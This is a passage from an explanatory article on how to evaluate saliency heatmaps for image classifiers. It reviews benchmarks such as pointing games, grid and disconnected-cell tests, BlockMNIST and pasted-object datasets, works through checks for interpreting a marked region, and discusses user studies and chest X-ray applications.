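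*Playing the network backward* (2026) measures the effect on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Some methods give a single value to a whole patch, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the maximum. Picking one of those pixels at random removed most of the advantage of two such methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. Averaging every map over the same 16 by 16 pixel cells brought the leading methods' scores closer together. Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and LRP-γ (a version of LRP that favours positive contributions) still led on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM++ was the best of the established methods on VGG-16, and two versions of LRP led on the transformer ViT-B/16.

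Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compare 13 methods on eight networks, most of them transformers. With bounding boxes, the activation-based methods again scored highest on convolutional networks and on most transformers. The paper also uses the energy pointing game, which measures how much of the whole map lies on the object and so is lower when the map marks other areas. With exact outlines instead of boxes, this score indicated that the lead came largely from saturation of the older measure, not from accurate localisation. On transformers with linear attention, which needs less computation than the usual kind, the activation-based methods did poorly even with boxes. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers.

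These results weaken the old ranking but don't reverse it for convolutional networks. The main objection also remains, because even a precise outline is a human annotation.

### Grids of single-class photographs

The grid pointing game combines photographs of different classes into one image. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used grids of two by two photographs, each of which the network had classified on its own with a confidence of at least 99%. They made a map for a class in the grid and calculated the share of its positive values that fell in the right cell:

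L_i = (sum of positive values in cell i) / (sum of positive values in the whole grid)

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The whole cell counts as correct, so a map's score does not drop if the network uses the water around a boat. The confidence threshold is meant to ensure that each photograph contains strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

On VGG11 and ResNet18, gradient-based maps localised poorly at the input pixels, where positive values were nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. But at the last convolutional layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did very badly at early layers. Rao and colleagues conclude that the usual comparison is unfair, because Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of the network and the gradient explains all of it.

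They also found that noise caused much of the gradient's poor localisation at the pixel level. In grids of 448 by 448 pixels, integrated gradients blurred with a kernel 257 pixels wide localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same images as Grad-CAM. On VGG11, blurring raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80.

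The two-animal example suggests why blurring helps. Adding up the products of derivative and pixel value within each region separated the cat from the dog, and a wide blur does much the same at every point. This depends on the network having no large constant terms. Blurring gradient times input helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet18, which uses batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values in each layer and adds a constant. Blurring also did not help when Rao and colleagues tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation.

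An extended study by Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same trends in seven networks. It added LRP, which localised well at every layer, including the pixels, but only with carefully chosen rules. The version that did best uses a signed rule in the fully connected layers. Sixt and colleagues found that positive rules produce nearly the same map for every class, but that combining them with this signed rule could still strengthen or weaken coarse regions of the map, which is all that a grid with four large cells requires. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) repeated the grid test on ResNet18 and found the same leaders, LRP at the pixels and Grad-CAM at the last layer.

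A grid still doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the other cells. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. They explained the score for one breed by occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and records the change in the score, and the heatmap marked both dogs. Occlusion measures the network's response directly, so the second dog evidently affected the score.

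We can calculate the penalty for such a map by treating the two-animal example as a two-cell grid. When the dog feature has no weight in the cat score, CAM gives 5 for the cat and 1 for the dog, so the map scores 5/6, or 83%. Although the map divides the cat score exactly, it loses 17 percentage points for correctly showing that the dog's fur raises that score.

### Networks with disconnected cells

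Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by changing the network. In their DiFull test, each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the layers that compute the class scores. Nothing outside a photograph can affect its scores, so any mark outside the photograph in a heatmap for those scores is false. Covering the other photographs with grey would give a weaker guarantee, because the shape and position of a grey patch can influence a network.

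One experiment puts two photographs of the same class in opposite corners of an image and explains a score computed from only the top left one. This tests whether a method marks anything that looks like the target, even where it can't have affected the score.

The ranking from the ordinary grid then changed. Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect at every layer, while Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did worse than on the ordinary grid because they marked both photographs of the class. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single weight for each whole feature map. LayerCAM doesn't use one and didn't have this problem. The table shows the effect with one cat feature and two cells.

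| | Cell that the score uses | Disconnected cell |
|---|---|---|
| Cat feature | 4 | 4 |
| Derivative of the cat score | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average derivative 0.5) | 2 | 2 |

In a network with average pooling, such as ResNet18, let w be the weight of a feature in the target's score and Z the number of positions in the grid. If the score averages over the whole grid, Grad-CAM's weight for the feature map is w/Z. If the score averages over only one of the four cells, the derivative is 4w/Z in that cell and zero in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the derivative over the whole grid, so its weight is still w/Z.

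Grad-CAM therefore produces the same heatmap from the same feature maps, whether the score depends on one cell or on all four. Suppose it marks a dog in another cell because the dog's fur activates a feature with a positive weight for "cat". That mark is correct in the ordinary network but false in the disconnected one, where the dog's cell doesn't affect the score.

Cutting the connections completely is artificial, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried a milder version, DiPart, in which the convolutions process the whole grid and only the pooling is separate. Some information then leaks across the borders between cells, but the results were similar. In the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, VGG16 was trained under the restriction that it couldn't use a strip at the bottom of the image, and the results support the same conclusion.

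A good score on DiFull is less informative than a bad one. The gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero by definition, so gradient-based methods pass even if their maps are uninformative inside the target's cell. Guided backpropagation also passes, although its maps barely depend on the class. Rao and colleagues state that their method can't be used to check marks within the target's cell. The result also doesn't transfer to an ordinary photograph of a cat and a dog, because the dog's pixels are connected to the cat score and the gradient with respect to them is generally not zero.

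### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) leaves the network intact and controls the training data. Each image in its BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the image's class. The null block contains the same square pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the class.

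The trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and replacing the null block with zeros left almost all predictions unchanged. Yet gradient-magnitude maps for a ResNet18 and a small fully connected network marked both blocks. The same happened with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to what they call feature leakage, in which the gradient marks places where the signal appears in other images as well as where it appears in the current one. They tested this by training networks on images in which the digit was always at the top. The marks on the null block then largely disappeared, although its content had not changed.

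They also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Suppose an image is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. A network can classify every image by adding up the first five numbers and checking the sign. The derivative of this sum is the same for all five, wherever the signal is, and zero for the last five. The theorem extends this to images with a little noise and a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, where one of the classifiers with the largest possible margin between the classes has gradients of equal size everywhere the signal could be. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

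One objection is that the gradient is still an accurate measure of the score's sensitivity. Making the null block look more like a digit could well affect the score, and the map marks the block for that reason. Shah and colleagues accept this reading and call the behaviour natural in hindsight, but point out that a user who wants to know what mattered in this image will misread the mark. The same explanation applies to the nearly blank patch in the two-animal example, which was marked as brightly as the cat. By analogy, a cat map may mark a dog partly because cats appear in that part of other photographs.

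Multiplying the gradient by the input would remove the leak in the list of ten numbers, since the unused places contain zeros. It doesn't remove the leak in BlockMNIST, because the null block isn't blank. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion all marked the null block too, and LRP sometimes marked only that block. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM.

The occlusion result is a reason to doubt that these marks are false. Occlusion marks a patch only if covering it changes the network's output, so the null block must have had some effect on the score, even though removing it hardly ever changed the prediction. Shah and colleagues established only that the block doesn't matter for the choice between 0 and 1, not that it has no influence on the score, which is what the maps explain.

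Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, removed the marks on the null block for nearly all the methods. It also helped in a test on ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues kept only the pixels with either the largest or the smallest gradients in each photograph, and trained new networks on the results. With standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest whenever less than about 40% of the pixels remained. With adversarially trained networks, they were more useful. This test assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original, which nobody can check directly.

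### Pasted objects of known importance

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one ResNet50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the object's identity does not help the scene network predict the scene.

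| Test images | Object network, accuracy | Scene network, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

A method should therefore mark the dog more strongly for the object network than for the scene network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the heatmap methods. The plain gradient showed little difference, and smoothing the gradient increased the difference.

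Yang and Kim also trained a series of scene networks in which a dog appeared in some scene classes but not in others. When only bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten scene classes contained dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. A heatmap for "bamboo forest" that highlights the dog is therefore correct for the first network but misleading for the last, even on the same photograph. Grad-CAM highlighted the dog less as it became less informative, while guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges for every network.

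Yang and Kim ran two further tests for false marks within one network. In the first, they measured how often the scene network's map gave the pasted object less weight than the piece of scene it covered. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, and guessing would be right about half the time. In the second, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it hardly changed any class score. In over 80% of images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still marked the dog much more strongly than the scene it replaced.

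Yang and Kim attribute this to methods that multiply by the input, such as integrated gradients and gradient times input, because the dog is visible in the input. That conflicts with the results from the pointing game and the grids, where multiplying by the activation or the input helped. Some of the difference may arise because Yang and Kim kept only positive values. A dog that leaves the score unchanged can still contain pixels that raise it and others that lower it by the same amount. A signed map would show both, and their values would add up to about zero, but with the negative values removed, the dog looks like evidence for the scene.

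We know from the benchmark only that the dog matters less to the scene network than to the object network. A correct heatmap for the scene network might still mark the dog, so no single map is certainly wrong. Removing the dog also uncovers more of the scene, which may be why accuracy rose slightly. "Dog" isn't one of the scene network's classes, so these tests cover irrelevant objects, not objects from the network's other classes. Yang and Kim present their benchmark as an easy first check, reasoning that a method that fails it will probably fail on harder images too.

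### Artificial images with a known answer

*AGOP as Explanation* (2026) describes two other benchmarks, which construct the whole image. XAI-TRIS consists of 8 by 8 pixel images with a mask of the informative pixels. CLEVR-XAI consists of realistic 3D scenes with questions and a mask of the objects that each question is about. Both masks mark what a network needs for the task. If a network instead used a shortcut outside the mask, a heatmap that showed this faithfully would score badly.

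*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses artificial images to compare automatic scoring rules. It runs five activation-based methods and five others on four networks, measures how closely each map matches the known answer, and checks which rules agree with that measurement. The activation-based maps come from the end of each network's shallowest stage, so their quality is little evidence of how good the usual last-layer maps are.

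## What a marked pixel says about the model's decision

Suppose a heatmap for "cat" marks the dog. Most people would conclude that the model used the dog to decide on "cat". That conclusion depends on four assumptions that people rarely state:

- The mark comes from the way this network scores the image, not from the way the method redraws it.
- The evidence behind the mark lies in the dog's own pixels, not in something next to them.
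- A mark means that the dog raises the cat score.
- Whatever raises the cat score also helps "cat" win against the other classes.

If any of these is false, the same mark needs a different reading.

| Reading | Effect of the dog on the cat score | Where to suspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against | Lowers it | Maps that drop the sign, such as the gradient heatmap |
| Shared evidence | Raises it, through fur that cats also have | Any faithful map of a single score |
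| Context | Raises it, because cats and dogs often appeared together in training | Any faithful map of a single score |
| Artefact of the backward rule | Unknown, possibly none | Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, positive versions of LRP |
| Spill from a coarse grid | Unknown, possibly none | CAM, Grad-CAM and other maps from a late layer |

Backward rules aren't the only source of artefacts, as the gradient's mark on the nearly blank patch and Grad-CAM's marks on disconnected cells showed.

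The usual conclusion fits well only when the dog is marked because it serves as context for "cat". If the dog is marked because it shares features with cats, such as fur, the network may use the fur without using anything that makes the animal a dog. If the dog is marked because it is evidence against "cat", the network did use the dog, but the dog made "cat" less likely.

### Checking a mark

Four steps separate most of these readings. The figures are for the two-animal example.

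1. **Keep the sign.** The gradient heatmap gives both animals a brightness of 0.75. Gradient times input gives the cat 2.5 and the dog −1.0, so the dog lowers the cat score. With Grad-CAM, this step means looking at the map before its final ReLU.
2. **Change the target.** For "dog", the values are −1.5 and 2.0. The map has changed, so it isn't just a copy of the image. It helps to try an unrelated class too, because maps for similar classes may overlap for good reasons. If the dog is equally bright for every class, the method is the likely cause.
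3. **Explain the difference between the scores.** Subtracting the dog's map from the cat's gives 4.0 for the cat and −3.0 for the dog. The shared fur cancels, and the dog still counts against "cat".
4. **Mask the region and run the model again.** Setting the dog's two pixels to zero turns off all three features on the right. The averages for cat, dog and fur change from 2, 1.5 and 2 to 2, 0 and 1.

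The new scores are:

cat = 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5
dog = −2 + 0 + 0.5 = −1.5

Masking the dog raises the cat score from 1.5 to 2.5 and the cat's probability from 73% to 98%, so the dog counted as evidence against the cat. Masking the cat instead lowers the cat score to −1.0 and the cat's probability to about 5%. In a real photograph, masking a piece of background of the same size is a useful control, because covering anything may change the score.

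Masking the dog raises the cat score by exactly 1.0, the amount that gradient times input assigned to the dog, but in a real network the heatmap and the masking test can give different results.

Masking with zeros doesn't separate shared evidence from context, because the cat score falls in both cases. To separate them, we can replace the dog with something that has its fur but none of its other features. In the example, the pixel values (1, 1) give a fur feature of 2, the same as the dog's, and no cat or dog feature. The table shows the results for different weights of the dog feature in the cat score.

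| Weight of the dog feature | Cat score with the dog | Cat score with plain fur instead | Cat score with zeros instead | Cat probability with the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (original) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 73% |
| −1/3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 88% |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 96% |

If the weight is 0, swapping the dog for plain fur does not change the score, so the dog contributed only shared evidence. If the weight is 0.5, the swap lowers the score by 0.75, so the network also uses the dog itself as context for a cat.

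Either replacement brings the cat's probability to 98% in every row. Even when the dog raises the cat score, removing the dog makes "cat" more probable, because the dog raises the dog score by more. So whether the model "used the dog to decide on cat" can depend on whether "decide" refers to the cat score or to the choice between the two classes. A masking test should record both the score and the probability.

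### The limits of masking

Training photographs don't normally contain blocks of zeros, so the score for a masked image may partly reflect the network's response to the mask itself. A mask in the shape of the dog preserves the dog's outline, while a rectangular mask also hides some background and perhaps part of the cat.

The fill also affects the measured score. The values (1, 1), which stood for plain fur above, could also describe a flat white patch. Covering the dog with white would then give a cat score of 3.0 instead of 2.5. The extra half point would come from the cover, because the network's fur feature responds to white.

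Repeating the test with several fills, such as zeros, a blur and a piece of the photograph's background, shows how much the result depends on the fill. None of them is neutral. Blurring, for example, probably pushed the probabilities towards one half in Wang and Wang's experiment. Smaller masks change the image less, and Williamson and colleagues cover only the brightest 5% of pixels, but this may leave most of a dog visible. Shah and colleagues trained a new network on masked images, so that its training data included masks, but the result then applies to the new network rather than the original.

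Masking one region at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, and either one alone is enough to lower the cat score by the full amount. The score would then rise only if both dogs were covered.

### When the dog is unmarked

It is equally risky to conclude from a cat map with no marks on the dog that the model ignored the dog. In the original example, Grad-CAM's final ReLU leaves the dog unmarked, but removing the dog from the image raises the model's probability for "cat" from 73% to 98%.

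A signed map would show this dog, but it can miss others. When the dog feature has a weight of −1/3, it lowers the cat score by as much as the dog's fur raises it. CAM then gives the dog's region a value of zero, and masking the region with zeros leaves the cat score at 2.5. The dog affects the decision even though both checks make it look irrelevant. Replacing it with plain fur raises the cat score to 3.0, and removing it raises the cat's probability from 88% to 98%. A map of the difference between the cat and dog scores would mark the dog at −2.0.

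In real networks, saturation can also keep the dog's influence from appearing in a gradient map, and wide receptive fields can make it appear over the cat in an activation-based map.

### What people conclude from heatmaps

Someone who sees only the finished heatmap can't run these checks. In the Grad-CAM study, people often had trouble telling which class a map was for. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can tell from a map if the model's prediction is right. They ran 19 studies of four explanation methods, each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The photographs came from ImageNet and a collection of bird species that laypeople find hard to identify. The main studies hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

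In one task, participants saw a prediction's explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the others, they saw explanations for four classes and picked the correct class or the one the model had predicted, depending on the task. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in these tasks. The table gives the percentages for Grad-CAM.

| Participants' answer | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
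|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the prediction correct | 72.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| Picked the correct class out of four | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Picked the model's prediction out of four | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

Participants believed two thirds of the wrong bird predictions, almost as many as the right ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The studies had no group without explanations, since hiding both the names and the maps would have left participants nothing to judge. The studies therefore can't show how much of the trust came from the maps and how much from a general tendency to answer yes.

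The four-way tasks are more informative. When the model misidentified a bird, participants found the correct class about as often as by guessing, but found the model's prediction twice as often. Williamson and colleagues cite *HIVE* as a sign that explanations hardly depend on the class. The bird results don't fit this claim well, because participants could not have found the model's prediction so often if the four maps had looked the same. The maps carried some information about which class the model favoured, but little about whether the model was right.

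Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether maps help people predict what a network will do. The network, a VGG16, could report several objects in one PASCAL VOC photograph. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether it would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs with the network's answers, and half of the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples. The maps showed evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue.

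Participants who saw maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). Showing the network's scores made no significant difference. Across all groups, participants' accuracy was 79.4% when the network was right, 46.9% when it reported an absent animal and 36.7% when it missed one that was present. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of error. These higher figures are consistent with the overall averages if they cover only participants who saw maps. In that case, the maps raised accuracy on missed animals from about 30% to 44% and hardly changed it when the network was right. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare these outcomes.

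The maps also changed what people looked for. When participants listed what they thought the network responded to, 83.9% of the features named by those who saw maps were things a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% for those who saw no maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that this draws attention away from contrast and lighting, which have no single location in an image. The maps themselves may also partly explain the weak result, because the study used LRP-α2β1, one of the rules that converged in Sixt and colleagues' tests.

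### Chest X-rays with several findings

Marks on other classes are a practical problem in chest X-rays, where one patient often has several conditions. The usual classifiers score each finding separately and make a yes-or-no decision on each, without a softmax across findings. Adding the same amount to every score would therefore change these decisions, so Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to maps of single scores doesn't apply. A map of the pneumonia score relates directly to the decision about pneumonia.

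A mark on another finding can still have several causes. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) reports that maps for lung lesions and pneumonia also marked areas of other findings in the same patient, and attributes this to the uneven numbers of training examples. The network may instead have learned to treat one finding as a sign of another because they often occur together. If covering fluid around the lungs lowers the pneumonia score, the mark on the fluid may correctly show that the network used it.

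*C²A* (2026) argues that standard models often produce a single compromised map for all findings because every score uses the same summary of the image. The maps for two findings would coincide if their class weights were also similar, which is plausible for findings that usually appear together, but a shared summary alone isn't enough.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings, using a separate map for each finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others provided a human benchmark. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 generally did best, but its brightest point hit the outlined area 29.4% less often than the benchmark radiologists' points, averaged over the findings. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several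 places.

A classifier can detect tubes, pacemakers and other support devices well even when its heatmap misses them. The classifier separated X-rays with and without devices almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the map's brightest point fell on a device in only 35.7% of cases. The network might recognise these patients by something other than the device, or the map might be too coarse to follow a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the model or the heatmap method is at fault. Their measures also don't record whether a point that missed its target fell on another finding.

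A hit isn't strong evidence either, because many findings usually appear in the same part of the chest. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the brightest area of each map, then moved a box of the same size to other positions. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position always counted as a hit under a loose standard. CAM and Grad-CAM clearly beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings in the ChestX-ray14 collection. In a second collection, radiologists' outlines passed the same test for four to seven of the seven or eight findings that Qiu counted.

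A heatmap can also mark a lesion regardless of which class the map is for. In a breast MRI example from *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), all the class-specific methods marked the malignant lesion, but so did most methods that don't use the class, so the mark alone can't show why the model chose "malignant" over "benign".

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested the use that matters most to a clinician, spotting a wrong prediction. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each reported finding, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest and whether this separated right reports from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for the DenseNet, where 0.5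 means no separation.

| Measure | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the Grad-CAM map on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Model's confidence (distance of its score from the threshold) | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Confidence was a better guide than the map at every site. Adding the map to a detector that already used confidence made almost no difference at the first two sites and lowered the AUROC by 0.023 in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false report comes from strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct report. Their measure is broad, since a pneumonia map that marks a collapsed lung still counts as concentrated on the chest. A more specific check for marks on the wrong finding might still help.

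Masking is feasible on these images. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) covers patches of each X-ray one at a time, running the model 256 times per case, and checks whether the patches marked by a heatmap have a strong effect on the output. It also compares how much the heatmap overlaps radiologists' markings with how much it overlaps shifted and random boxes. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all the checks, while every vision-language model (which takes both images and text) failed at least one. This is more favourable to classifiers than Qiu's result, though the two papers used different X-rays for the box comparison.

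### Choosing a map for the question

A map that departs from the classifier can be better for finding an object. Qiu's method, PACE, multiplies a class map by a second map of how unusual each patch looks compared with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a network trained without diagnoses. On DenseNet-121, PACE beat the moved boxes on five or six of the seven findings, though Qiu designed it using the same annotated boxes. It also reflected the classifier's response to covered patches less faithfully than CAM or Grad-CAM did. If outlines are available for training, a network trained to locate objects will usually work better than any of these maps.

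A signed map of a score is the right starting point for finding what that score depends on. CAM without a final ReLU suits networks with average pooling, and HiResCAM suits those that end in one fully connected layer. Gradient times input or integrated gradients can give pixel-level detail, preferably summed over whole objects. Masking should then confirm any mark that matters. The plain gradient is useful for the narrower question of which small changes to the pixels would change the score most.

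To explain why a model chose one class over another, we need to map the difference between their scores, keep the sign of each pixel's value, and name the rival class. When several rivals have close scores, Wang and Wang's weighted contrast compares the chosen class with all of them together. Some chest X-ray classifiers make a separate yes-or-no decision for each condition. A doctor can ask why such a model reported pneumonia, but the model didn't choose pneumonia over fluid around the lungs, because it could have reported both.
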